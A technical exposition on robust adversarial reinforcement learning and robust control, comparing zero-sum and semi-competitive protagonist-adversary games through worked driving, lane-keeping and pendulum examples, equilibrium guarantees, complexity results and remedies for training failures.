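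Keeping the game zero-sum by subtracting the adversary's bonus from the protagonist's reward does not always give a safer result, because it can lead the protagonist to avoid a safe road. Suppose road A earns 0.9 instead of 0 under a strong disturbance, and everything else stays the same. Without a bonus, the protagonist chooses A, which is now the better road against a strong adversary. It still chooses A if a bonus of 2 affects only the adversary's reward. But if the bonus is also subtracted from the protagonist's reward, the protagonist chooses B, because the adversary would be mild on A and the protagonist would lose 2 points.

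### Constant rewards when episodes can end early

A constant reward at each step can stop a game from being strictly competitive if a crash ends the episode. The harm depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty for a crash.

Suppose the adversary receives 1 point per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the episode continues until there is a crash. Suppose also that the protagonist's only reward is -50 points for a crash. An adversary that causes a crash gains 50 points at once but gives up all later points, which have a discounted value of $0.99/(1-0.99)=99$, so it does better by keeping the car on the road. The protagonist then trains against an adversary that protects it, even though neither reward function includes a term for protection.

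Making the game zero-sum again creates a different problem. If the 1 point per step is deducted from the protagonist's score, the protagonist will lose 99 points over the remaining steps unless it crashes, and it loses only 50 by crashing. Its best strategy is now to crash, while the adversary's is to prevent the crash. The same can happen in ordinary single-agent training if a designer penalizes every second of driving to encourage speed.

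The cooperative reward of up to 6 points per step in Ma and colleagues' game carries the same risk whenever a crash ends the episode. A mild adversary then has two reasons not to cause a crash. Mild disturbances earn it points immediately, and prolonging the episode lets it earn more later, which is a separate incentive from a preference for mild disturbances.

### A price on disturbance in robust control

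Engineers had put a price on disturbance long before anyone trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. In $H_\infty$ control, the field from which Pinto and colleagues took the idea for RARL, a controller chooses an input $u$ to keep a cost low, and an adversary chooses a disturbance $w$ to make the cost high. The designer wants a guarantee that the cost never exceeds some multiple $p$ of the squared disturbance. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) shows how this turns into a game. The ratio of cost to squared disturbance stays at or below $p$ for every disturbance exactly when

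$$\max_w \big[\text{cost} - p\,\|w\|^2\big] \le 0.$$

The ratio the designer will accept is now the penalty per unit of squared disturbance. The controller minimises the expression in brackets and the adversary maximises it, so the game is zero-sum even though the adversary is penalised for its disturbances. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses this form of the game to train a quadrotor controller with deep reinforcement learning.

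A one-step example shows what the price does. Suppose a car is a distance $x$ from the centre of its lane. The controller corrects by $u$, a gust moves the car by $w$, and the players solve

$$\min_u \max_w \; (x+u+w)^2 + u^2 - p w^2.$$

The first term penalises the car's final distance from the centre, and the second penalises the effort of steering.

1. With no gust, the controller minimises $(x+u)^2+u^2$ and chooses $u=-x/2$. It corrects half of the error.
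2. With a gust, fix $u$ and find the adversary's best reply. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $x+u+w = pw$, so $w = (x+u)/(p-1)$. This is a maximum only if $p$ is greater than 1.
3. Put that reply back into the cost, which becomes $\frac{p}{p-1}(x+u)^2+u^2$. The adversary has in effect made the remaining error more expensive.
4. Minimising over $u$ gives $u = -\frac{p}{2p-1}\,x$.

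| Price $p$ | Controller's correction $u$ | Adversary's gust $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | $-x/2$ | 0 |
| 2 | $-2x/3$ | $x/3$ |
| 1.25 | $-5x/6$ | $2x/3$ |

As the price $p$ falls, the adversary pushes harder and the controller corrects more. The controller's strategy also limits the cost under every gust, including those the adversary would not choose. At $p=2$, the real cost $(x+u+w)^2+u^2$ is never more than $\frac{2}{3}x^2 + 2w^2$. The bound exceeds the cost by exactly $(w - x/3)^2$, so the two are equal only at the adversary's chosen gust, $w = x/3$.

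When the penalty weight is below 1, the adversary gains more from a larger gust than it loses to the penalty, however large the gust already is, and no correction keeps the cost finite. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) describes the same problem in a much more general setting, where a suitable controller may not exist if the designer demands too small a ratio. The first task is therefore to find the lowest ratio that a controller can achieve.

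When both players share a single cost, the adversary's penalty for its disturbance counts as a credit to the controller. With one step, this credit does not change the best strategies, because $pw^2$ depends only on the adversary's own action. With several steps it can, as in the two-roads example. Control engineers use designs with and without the credit. In mixed $H_2/H_\infty$ control, the adversary still incurs the penalty, but the controller minimises only its ordinary cost. *Stochastic Bounded Real Lemma and H∞ Control of Difference Systems* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats both designs as cases of one Nash game with two adjustable costs, whose parameter values determine which design results.

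The difference appears when the lane example has two steps and each player acts at both. The total cost is the square of the final distance plus the squares of both corrections, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 2 times each squared gust. At the last step, the controller corrects two thirds of the remaining error $x_1$ in both designs, and its real cost is $\frac{8}{9}x_1^2$. In the zero-sum design, subtracting the adversary's penalty of $\frac{2}{9}x_1^2$ reduces this to $\frac{2}{3}x_1^2$. The zero-sum controller therefore gives less weight at the first step to the error it leaves behind. It corrects one half of the starting error, while the controller in the mixed design corrects four sevenths.

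Here the semi-competitive controller corrects more at the start. The zero-sum controller's objective counts the adversary's future disturbance penalties as a gain, although a real gust of wind gives the controller no such benefit. In return, the zero-sum design guarantees a bound on the ratio of cost to disturbance for every gust.

The mixed design is also harder to compute. In *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022), a single backward calculation gives the value of the zero-sum game and the worst disturbance at each step. In *A Riccati Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2026), the mixed design needs two equations, one for each player's criterion, which must be solved together because each involves the other player's policy.

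### Additions that leave the equilibria alone

Some added rewards are safe even when actions affect later states and episodes end early. The best-known kind is potential-based shaping, which gives a learner hints along the way when the real reward comes late. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. A player that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ then receives the extra reward

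$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For instance, the adversary's potential could be 10 when the car is near the edge of the road and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adversary gains 9.9 points when it pushes the car to the edge, loses 0.1 for each further step there, and loses 10 when the car returns to the middle. The adversary gets an early signal that it is close to causing a crash, but it cannot gain points overall by moving the car back and forth.

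Over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which neither player can influence. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) uses the same cancellation for games that never end, where discounting removes the last term.

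*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of a single learner. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the result to Markov games with any number of players. Each player can have its own potential, and the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. If a designer shapes only the adversary's reward in a zero-sum game, the players' rewards no longer cancel at each step, but their returns from a given start still add to a constant, so the game remains strictly competitive.

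Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that if an extra reward for moving between states does not come from a potential, it changes the equilibrium in some game. Their proof uses a player that can reach the same state directly or through an intermediate one. Without a potential, the extra rewards on the two routes can differ by some amount $\Delta$ after discounting. If the real reward favours the route with the smaller extra reward by $\Delta/2$, the extra reward reverses the player's choice. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to check.

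The requirement that the last state has zero potential also explains why constant rewards can change the best strategies. In a game that never ends, a reward of 1 per step is the same as shaping with a potential of −100 in every state, since $0.99\times(-100)+100=1$. If the game can end, the last state must have a potential of 0, so the shaping reward on the final step is $0+100=100$ instead of 1. A constant reward of 1 therefore leaves the best strategies unchanged only if the final step gives 100, the discounted total of receiving 1 per step forever. With that final reward, the adversary in the earlier example would lose nothing by causing a crash.

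Shaping must leave the equilibrium unchanged, so it can't make an adversary's disturbances milder. A designer who wants milder disturbances has to add a term to the adversary's objective and decide whether to subtract the same term from the protagonist's.

DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, makes that payment in full. Each player in Stratego has 40 pieces whose types are hidden from the opponent. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash by self-play and added a penalty that discourages each player from moving away from a reference policy. Such penalties, called regularizers, steady the learning, which in competitive games can otherwise circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the players' policies and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ the reference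 policies, player 1's reward in the one-step version becomes

$$r_1 - \eta\log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Player 2's reward has the same two terms with their signs reversed, so whatever one player loses by departing from its reference, the other gains. The modified game remains zero-sum. In a single step, a player's own penalty would have been enough, since the opponent's term cannot affect its best response. In Stratego, each move changes the positions that the opponent will face, so penalties without the matching credits could have changed the game in the same way as the bonus on the two roads.

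The modified game still has a different equilibrium from the original, because the penalty pulls both players towards their reference policies. Perolat and colleagues remove this distortion by training until the policies settle, making the result the new reference, and starting again. In one-step games, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game. In their matching-pennies example, player 1's reference policy initially shows heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After the first round, with $\eta=0.2$, that falls to 89.6 per cent.

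DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and more than 97 per cent of its games against earlier Stratego programs. These results do not show how much the matching credits contributed, because the complete system also removes very unlikely moves after training. The penalty in *ARC* is similar in form, but *ARC* gives the adversary no matching credit. It also never replaces the reference, so the penalty permanently favours the original way of driving, as Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden intended.

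## What each kind of game guarantees against the worst opponent

A designer who trains a policy against one adversary hopes it will also do well against others. In a zero-sum game, if training reaches an equilibrium, a theorem guarantees that the policy will do at least as well against any other opponent as it did in training. In a semi-competitive game, the equilibrium policy may do much worse against a new opponent.

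In a constructed game, the protagonist is a car that braces for a gust from the left or the right while the adversary chooses which side the gust comes from. If the car braces for the correct side, it earns 1 and the adversary earns 0. Otherwise, the car earns 0 and the adversary earns 1. The payoffs always add to 1, so the game is strictly competitive. If the car braces for each side at random with equal probability, it earns ½ on average whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that chooses sides by tossing a coin limits every policy to an average of ½. This amount is both the value of the game and the protagonist's security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself.

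### The zero-sum guarantee

Every discounted zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a value in this sense. A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can find it with a method that goes back to Shapley:

1. Guess a value for every state, such as 0.
2. For each state, write a one-step payoff table. Each entry is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected guess for the next state.
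3. Solve each table as a one-step zero-sum game, and use the results as the new guesses.
4. Repeat.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as Zhang and colleagues explain. If the bracing game repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the guesses are 0, 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, approaching 5. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) states that the calculation leaves only the true values unchanged. Shapley's own games had a chance of stopping at every step, which keeps expected payoffs finite, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry. The chance of stopping therefore has the same effect as discounting.

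Now let $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ be equilibrium policies for the protagonist and the adversary. For all other policies $\mu$ and $\nu$,

$$J_1(\mu,\nu^*) \;\le\; J_1(\mu^*,\nu^*) \;\le\; J_1(\mu^*,\nu).$$

The left inequality holds because $\mu^*$ is a best response. The right one is the guarantee, and it depends on the game being zero-sum. The adversary's return is $-J_1$, so if it cannot raise its own return, it cannot lower the protagonist's. With any other reward, an adversary at equilibrium may still be able to lower the protagonist's return further, but doing so would not raise its own.

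*Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) calls a strategy optimal if it guarantees the value against any opponent strategy, including those that use memory. As Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), an opponent facing a fixed policy that depends only on the current state has an ordinary single-agent problem, so it gains nothing from remembering the past or randomising.

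Equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game are also interchangeable. If two training runs each reach an equilibrium, the protagonist from the first run earns at least the game's value against any adversary, and the adversary from the second holds any protagonist to at most that value. When these two play each other, the protagonist therefore earns exactly the value, and neither can do better by changing its policy. The designer can use the protagonist from either run.

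With three players, these properties can fail even if the rewards sum to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) gives an example in which player a must show heads, while players b and c can each show heads or tails. Player a wins a point from b if their coins match and loses one to b if they differ. Player b plays the same game with c. In one equilibrium the players earn −1, 0 and 1, and in another they all earn 0. Player c could guarantee itself 0 by tossing its coin, but it does not do so in any equilibrium. A designer who adds a second adversary with its own reward can therefore lose the guarantee even if the game stays zero-sum.

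### Limits of the guarantee in practice

The guarantee covers only the disturbances that the game includes, so a value of ½ in the bracing game guarantees nothing against a gust from behind. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) makes this limit explicit by pairing an ordinary Markov game with an uncertainty set, which contains all the reward functions and transition probabilities that might be true. The paper defines robustness over that set.

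Enlarging the uncertainty set can make the game much harder to solve. McMahan and colleagues prove that even a one-step zero-sum game with uncertain rewards can be as hard as a general nonzero-sum game, because each player plans for its own worst case. Suppose a payoff to the protagonist could be anything from 0 to 2, and the adversary loses the same amount. The protagonist plans on receiving 0 and the adversary plans on losing 2, so their planned payoffs no longer cancel. If the margin of error differs from cell to cell, it acts like a common part added to the game. The difficulty disappears if the penalty for uncertainty splits into one part that depends only on the protagonist's policy and another that depends only on the adversary's. The game is then equivalent to a zero-sum game with own-action terms, which a computer can solve efficiently. Widely used uncertainty sets, such as one that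 lets every payoff be wrong by up to the same amount, have this property.

The theorem also assumes that both players can randomise. If each player in the bracing game must stick to one action, the car can guarantee only 0, while the adversary concedes 1 whichever side it picks, so no equilibrium exists. A neural network that always outputs the same steering angle in the same state cannot randomise either.

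Deep reinforcement learning finds an equilibrium only approximately, if at all. Suppose training stops at a pair of policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ where neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. The protagonist could have switched to $\mu^*$ and earned at least the value $v$, so it already earns at least $v-\varepsilon$. A different adversary can reduce this by at most another $\varepsilon$, so the worst case is at least $v-2\varepsilon$. This bound helps only if the designer knows $\varepsilon$. Measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the best response to each policy, and in a large simulator the designer can only search for these responses and may not find them.

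Some convergence results apply to the average of the policies played during training, rather than to the final policy that the designer keeps. Zhang and colleagues describe such a result for repeated one-step zero-sum games. It uses regret, the average amount by which a player falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If both players' regret is at most $\varepsilon$, their policies averaged over the whole run are within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium, but their final policies may not be. For example, a car that switches between bracing left and bracing right during training can brace each way half the time on average, while its final policy always braces for the same side and guarantees nothing.

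### What a nonzero-sum equilibrium lacks

In the next version of the bracing game, the adversary gets a bonus of 2 for catching the car with a push from the left. The table lists the protagonist's payoff first.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Brace right | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

If the car braces left with probability $p$, the adversary earns $3(1-p)$ by pushing from the left and $p$ by pushing from the right. These are equal at $p = ¾$, so the car braces left three quarters of the time at the game's only equilibrium. The adversary pushes from each side half the time, and the protagonist earns ½.

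If the adversary starts pushing only from the right, it still earns ¾, but the protagonist's payoff falls to ¼. Bracing left half the time would have guaranteed the protagonist ½ against any adversary. The equilibrium policy earns no more than this cautious policy in training and guarantees half as much.

The same gap appears in the previous section's example of the two roads. Road A, the semi-competitive choice, earns 1 in play, but its worst case is 0, which is lower than road B's worst case of 0.5.

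A protagonist earns at least its security level at an equilibrium, even in a nonzero-sum game, because it could otherwise do better by switching to the policy that guarantees that level. But if it keeps its equilibrium policy, an adversary other than the one it trained with can push its return below that level.

A weaker guarantee still holds in a one-step game if the adversary's bonus $c(b)$ depends only on its own action. The equilibrium is then the same as in the zero-sum game with payoff $u - c(b)$. If that game has value $v'$, the protagonist's equilibrium policy earns at least $v' + c(b)$ against each action $b$. In the earlier driving example, the bonus shifts protection from strong pushes to mild ones. The bonus for a mild push was 3 and $v'$ is ⅓, so the policy is guaranteed 3⅓ against a mild push but only ⅓ against a strong one, while always driving slowly guarantees 1.

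Nonzero-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. The two-road game has equilibria that give the protagonist 1 and 0.5. Their strategies are not interchangeable, since the protagonist that chose A gets 0 if it meets the adversary that threatened to be strong there. The outcome of training then depends on which equilibrium the learning process tends to reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) discusses noisy independent learners that settle on the equilibrium that is safer when each is unsure what the other will do, even if another equilibrium gives both a higher payoff. Garrido-Merchán considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate target for learning in general-sum games.

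Who moves first can also matter. In Stackelberg play, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its best response. In a one-step zero-sum game, the leader loses nothing by committing to a mixed strategy, so the protagonist in the original bracing game gets ½ whether it leads, follows or moves at the same time. With the bonus, it does better by leading. If it commits to bracing left 74 per cent of the time, the adversary would earn 0.78 by pushing from the left and 0.74 from the right, so it pushes from the left and the protagonist earns 0.74. But this higher payoff depends on the adversary pursuing its bonus, because the same policy earns only 0.26 against an adversary that pushes from the right.

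A training schedule can accidentally make the protagonist a leader that in effect commits first. This happens if the adversary trains to its best response after every small change to the protagonist, and the protagonist's updates take that response into account. The protagonist's training score can then rise above the equilibrium payoff while its worst-case payoff falls.

### How hard each game is to solve

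Linear programming efficiently finds an equilibrium in a one-step zero-sum game, but finding one in the general nonzero-sum case is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium in a two-player Markov game is hard when the players take turns and the discount factor is ½. The result applies to equilibria that hold from every starting state and use policies that depend only on the current state. At this discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so the difficulty does not come from planning far ahead.

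Their proof turns a circuit into a game. At each state, one player chooses between two actions, and the probability of one of them represents a number between 0 and 1. The rewards in small groups of states force these numbers to behave approximately like the inputs and outputs of a gate at any equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium therefore means finding consistent values for the whole circuit, which is known to be PPAD-hard. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) also proves PPAD-hardness.

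More players make the problem harder. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that in two-player games with perfect information, Lemke's algorithm can find an exact equilibrium, although not necessarily quickly. With three players, the only equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which cannot be written exactly as fractions.

These are worst-case results, so a particular semi-competitive driving game may still be easy to solve. Some such games are equivalent to zero-sum games. The hardness results also assume that policies depend only on the current state. If policies can also depend on the number of steps taken, a designer who knows the game can approximate an equilibrium of a turn-based game by working backwards from a distant final step.

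The cost of training by gradients, which adjust each policy in the direction that improves its score, also differs. Luo and colleagues compare games in which each player's payoff curves downwards in its own strategy, so that it has a single peak. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the slopes can change, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$, which are numbers here and not policies, be the least curvature for each player. Before logarithmic factors, the number of gradient calculations needed to approach the equilibrium is of order

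$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{\mu\nu}} \;\text{ for zero-sum games and }\; \frac{L}{\min(\mu,\nu)} \;\text{ for general-sum ones.}$$

With $L=100$, $\mu=0.01$ and $\nu=1$, the zero-sum bound is 1,000 and the general-sum bound is 10,000. The bounds are the same when both curvatures are equal, so the advantage of a zero-sum game comes from cases where one payoff is flat and the other is sharply curved. The zero-sum bound is known to be the best possible, but the general-sum bound is only what existing methods achieve, and a better method might reduce it.

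The fast methods for zero-sum games do not apply directly to nonzero-sum games. Luo and colleagues found that a standard way to speed up these methods turns a nonzero-sum game into a Stackelberg game, whose solution can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm instead replaces the common part of the payoffs with a linear approximation at the current strategies. The resulting game has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game. The algorithm solves it while penalising large changes in strategy, approximates again at the new strategies, and repeats.

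The new bound grows with $\delta$, which measures how far the game is from zero-sum. In the numerical example, the bound is about 1,100 at $\delta = 0.0001$ and about 2,000 at $\delta = 0.01$. At $\delta = 1$ it is nearly 11,000 and no longer an improvement. The new bound also has an extra logarithmic factor. Neural-network policies do not generally have payoffs with a single peak, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to how much training such a policy needs.

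### Training in one game and testing in another

A defender of semi-competitive training can reply that the training game doesn't have to match the test game. The designer wants a policy that drives well, and an equilibrium of the training game is only a means of getting one. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in multi-agent learning between researchers who aim for equilibrium and those who aim for the best strategy against a fixed class of opponents. The worst opponent may be the wrong class to train against when the real disturbance is something like wind, which isn't chosen to make the car crash.

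The example with fast and slow driving shows when this reply works. The semi-competitive policy earns 3⅓ against mild pushes and ⅓ against strong ones, while the zero-sum policy earns 2 and 1. The semi-competitive policy has the higher average as long as fewer than two thirds of real pushes are strong. However, a designer who knew that the share was below two thirds could do better without any adversary, since always driving fast earns 4 against mild pushes and has a higher average than both policies in that range. A semi-competitive adversary is more useful when the designer does not know how often strong pushes will occur and wants a compromise.

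Whichever kind of game produced a policy, the designer still needs to know how well it does against a hostile opponent. The fresh-adversary test estimates this by freezing the policy and training a new adversary against it. Littman used this test on his soccer policies, and Pinto and colleagues used it on their walkers. Only the adversary learns, so the test avoids the difficulties of finding an equilibrium.

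The new adversary's reward must be the exact negative of the protagonist's real reward, with no training bonus. Against the car that braces left 74 per cent of the time, an adversary that still received its bonus would push from the left. The measured score would then be 0.74, although the worst-case score is 0.26.

The test bounds the worst case from one side only. For any adversary $\nu'$ that it finds,

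$$\min_{\nu} J_1(\hat\mu,\nu) \;\le\; J_1(\hat\mu,\nu').$$

Apart from sampling error, the true worst case is therefore no better than the measured return, and it may be much worse. A low score demonstrates a real weakness, but a high score may mean either that the policy is robust or that the new adversary trained badly. In a small game with known rules, the designer can hold the protagonist's policy fixed and compute the worst adversary exactly with Shapley's procedure, but this is infeasible in a large driving simulator.

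A policy can score higher against a trained adversary than it would in its true worst case, which complicates comparisons between training methods. Suppose policy X scores 60 in the test and policy Y scores 50. X's true worst case could still be 20 and Y's 45, if X's weakness is harder for an adversary to find. Such a reversal is less likely if the designer trains several new adversaries for longer, from different random starts, and keeps the most damaging one. The designer should then measure the return against that adversary again on new episodes, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If the new adversary can take actions that the training adversary lacked, such as a push from behind, the test also checks for disturbances that the original game left out.

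## Where strictly competitive training fails, and repairs that keep it strictly competitive

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer give three reasons for moving away from the zero-sum game. The protagonist may become too cautious. The adversary may learn faster than the protagonist and keep its performance low. The adversary may also settle on one extreme disturbance, which the protagonist then learns to expect. Excessive caution is a fault of the zero-sum objective, since even perfect training would produce it. The other two problems arise while the policies are learning, so a better training procedure might remove them without changing either player's reward.

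### Excessive caution

A zero-sum adversary gains only by raising the protagonist's cost, so the protagonist prepares for the worst disturbance within the limit, however rare. In the earlier one-step lane example, the best controller for a calm day corrects half of the starting error $x$, at a cost of $0.5x^2$. With a disturbance price of 2, the zero-sum controller corrects two thirds, which costs $0.56x^2$ on a calm day, or 11 per cent more. At a price of 1.25, it corrects five sixths and costs 44 per cent more. In return, the zero-sum controller's guaranteed cost rises more slowly with the size of the gust.

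*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on an equivalence that explains the protagonist's caution. The protagonist in a zero-sum game against an imaginary adversary has the same best policy as a single risk-averse agent that uses an exponential function to give bad outcomes extra weight. A designer who finds the protagonist too cautious has therefore in effect asked for too much risk aversion.

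The simplest remedy is to weaken the adversary. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) considers control problems in which the disturbance has a random part and an adversarial part, and the average power of the adversarial part is at most $\varepsilon$. The problem becomes ordinary control when $\varepsilon = 0$ and $H_\infty$ control when there is no random part. A designer can choose a point between these two without changing the adversary's goal.

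Experiments on simulated bodies show little sign of excessive caution. In ordinary conditions, Pinto and colleagues' best RARL policies roughly matched or beat the baseline. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) trained a policy to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright, in simulation and on a real rod with one motor for each player. They report that zero-sum training beat ordinary training both with and without disturbances.

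Gu and colleagues tuned the adversary's strength so that the protagonist could still perform as well as it would have without one, which made an overly cautious policy unlikely. There is also less room for caution in controlling a pendulum than in driving a car, which can always slow down. *ARC* adds an auxiliary loss because a driving policy that is best against adversaries may do badly among ordinary drivers.

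### A separate game for safety

Another way to limit caution is to play the zero-sum game over safety alone and let a separate policy pursue the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines safety by a function $h$ that is zero or more in every acceptable state. For a car, $h$ could be the distance to the edge of the road, with negative values off the road. The safety score of a drive is the lowest value $h$ reaches. A safety policy tries to raise this score and a safety adversary tries to lower it.

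Solving this game identifies what Li and colleagues call the robust invariant set, the states from which the protagonist can stay safe against every allowed disturbance. A car one metre from the edge and heading outwards at speed is still on the road, but it may be outside this set because a push could send it off whatever the driver does. Inside the set, the task policy maximises its ordinary reward against a second adversary, which attacks performance. It may use any action that keeps the car in the set, so the safety requirement restricts it only near the set's boundary. Outside the set, safety is no longer certain, so the task policy copies the safety policy.

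In the version for neural networks, the task policy learns to respect the boundary through a penalty whose weight rises wherever the safety score is negative. Nothing checks its actions once training ends. A designer could add a check by keeping the safety policy as a filter, which would take over whenever the task policy chose an action with a negative safety score. The task policy could then take more risks, but the filter would be only as reliable as the learned safety scores.

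Li and colleagues tested their method, DRAC, on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. They measured rewards and safety violations with no adversary, with a safety adversary and with a performance adversary. Only DRAC and a simpler version without the performance adversary stayed safe in all three conditions, and DRAC earned considerably more than the simpler version. A variant of RARL with a bonus for safe states violated the safety limits heavily even with no adversary. In that condition, DRAC also earned more than two methods designed for safety without disturbances, so its robustness did not make it overly cautious.

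The comparison under attack favours DRAC, though, because both test adversaries came from DRAC's own training and most of the other methods had not trained against them. Testing each method against its own new adversary would have been fairer.

### An adversary that learns too fast

Knocking a walking robot over is easier than keeping it upright. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The protagonist then spends its training falling over and collects little experience of walking. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker that faced a zero-sum adversary. In many of them, the walker's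 torso is low and tilted and it has almost no forward speed.

A game from Kamalaruban and colleagues shows how a protagonist can get stuck even if both players learn at the same rate. The protagonist picks a number $\theta$ and the adversary a number $\omega$, each between −2 and 2. The protagonist earns

$$\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

and the adversary loses the same amount. At the equilibrium both numbers are 0, and so is the payoff. Suppose that both players start at 1 and keep adjusting their numbers in whichever direction improves their own payoff.

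1. At the start the payoff is 0. The protagonist raises $\theta$, and the adversary lowers $\omega$.
2. Against any fixed positive $\omega$, the protagonist's worst choice is $\theta = 1/(2\omega)$. At first this is 0.5, and the protagonist moves away from it. But as $\omega$ falls, the worst choice rises and catches up.
3. They meet at $\theta \approx 1.37$ and $\omega \approx 0.37$, where the payoff is −0.25. Both slopes are now zero, so neither player moves.

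The protagonist has ended at its worst possible reply to this adversary. Any other number would give it a higher reward, but the slope there is zero, so it has no direction to move in. A small nudge does not help either, because if the product $\theta\omega$ drifts from 0.5, the adversary's adjustments pull it back about fourteen times as strongly as the protagonist's push it away.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient training gets trapped in this way whenever $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5. Their remedy, MixedNE-LD, adds random noise to each update, so that training samples from a spread of policies instead of following a single path. Even where both slopes are zero, the noise moves the players towards the equilibrium on average.

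Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL's alternating updates in linear-quadratic games. In these games, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and both actions, and the costs are squares. In their example, the state is a single number, the error $x$, which changes by

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t.$$

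The controller chooses $u = -Kx$ and the adversary chooses $w = -Lx$, so each step multiplies the error $x$ by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The controller minimises the total of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736w^2$ over all steps, and the adversary maximises it. At the equilibrium, $K$ is about −5.5 and $L$ is about 0.88, and each step reduces the error to 36 per cent of its previous size.

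Alternating training can miss this equilibrium even with exact gradients. Suppose it starts with $K = -4.6$ and no disturbance. At each step, the error shrinks to 63 per cent of its previous size, so the controller seems sound. The adversary then raises $L$ on its turn. Once $L$ passes about 2.47, the system becomes unstable. The error stops shrinking and the cost grows without limit, far outweighing the adversary's penalty for its disturbances, so training cannot continue.

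A start at $K = -6.6$ avoids this, because that controller can withstand its worst adversary, which settles at $L \approx -2.56$. Training now fails on the controller's turn, when the controller weakens its correction against the fixed adversary until the system is unstable. At every step the adversary incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$, which the zero-sum game subtracts from the controller's cost. Close to the point of instability, the controller's own cost is only about $9.6x^2$ per step, so keeping the error large lowers its total cost.

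Zhang, Hu and Başar's repair keeps the same rewards but changes the training schedule so that the adversary trains to its best response after every small change to the controller. If the first controller can withstand its worst adversary and the steps are small enough, every later controller can too, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium policy of this zero-sum game. In a nonzero-sum game, the same schedule could instead turn the protagonist into a leader that exploits the adversary's replies.

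The schedule takes a lot of computation because each step for the protagonist requires a complete training run for the adversary. The proof covers only linear systems, so it does not apply to a walking robot. The designer also needs a suitable first controller, which Zhang, Hu and Başar obtain with methods from $H_\infty$ control.

For larger tasks, researchers have tried a curriculum, which starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it over time. Curriculum Adversarial Training raises the adversary's strength on a hand-set schedule. QARL, which Reddi and colleagues published in 2024, instead limits how rationally the adversary behaves. In the standard model of bounded rationality, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is its gain from the action and $\tau$ is a temperature. If a strong push gains the adversary 1 and a mild push gains it 0,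 it pushes strongly 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, 73 per cent at 1, and almost always at 0.1. QARL lowers the temperature during training, which gives the protagonist time to learn before it meets a fully hostile opponent.

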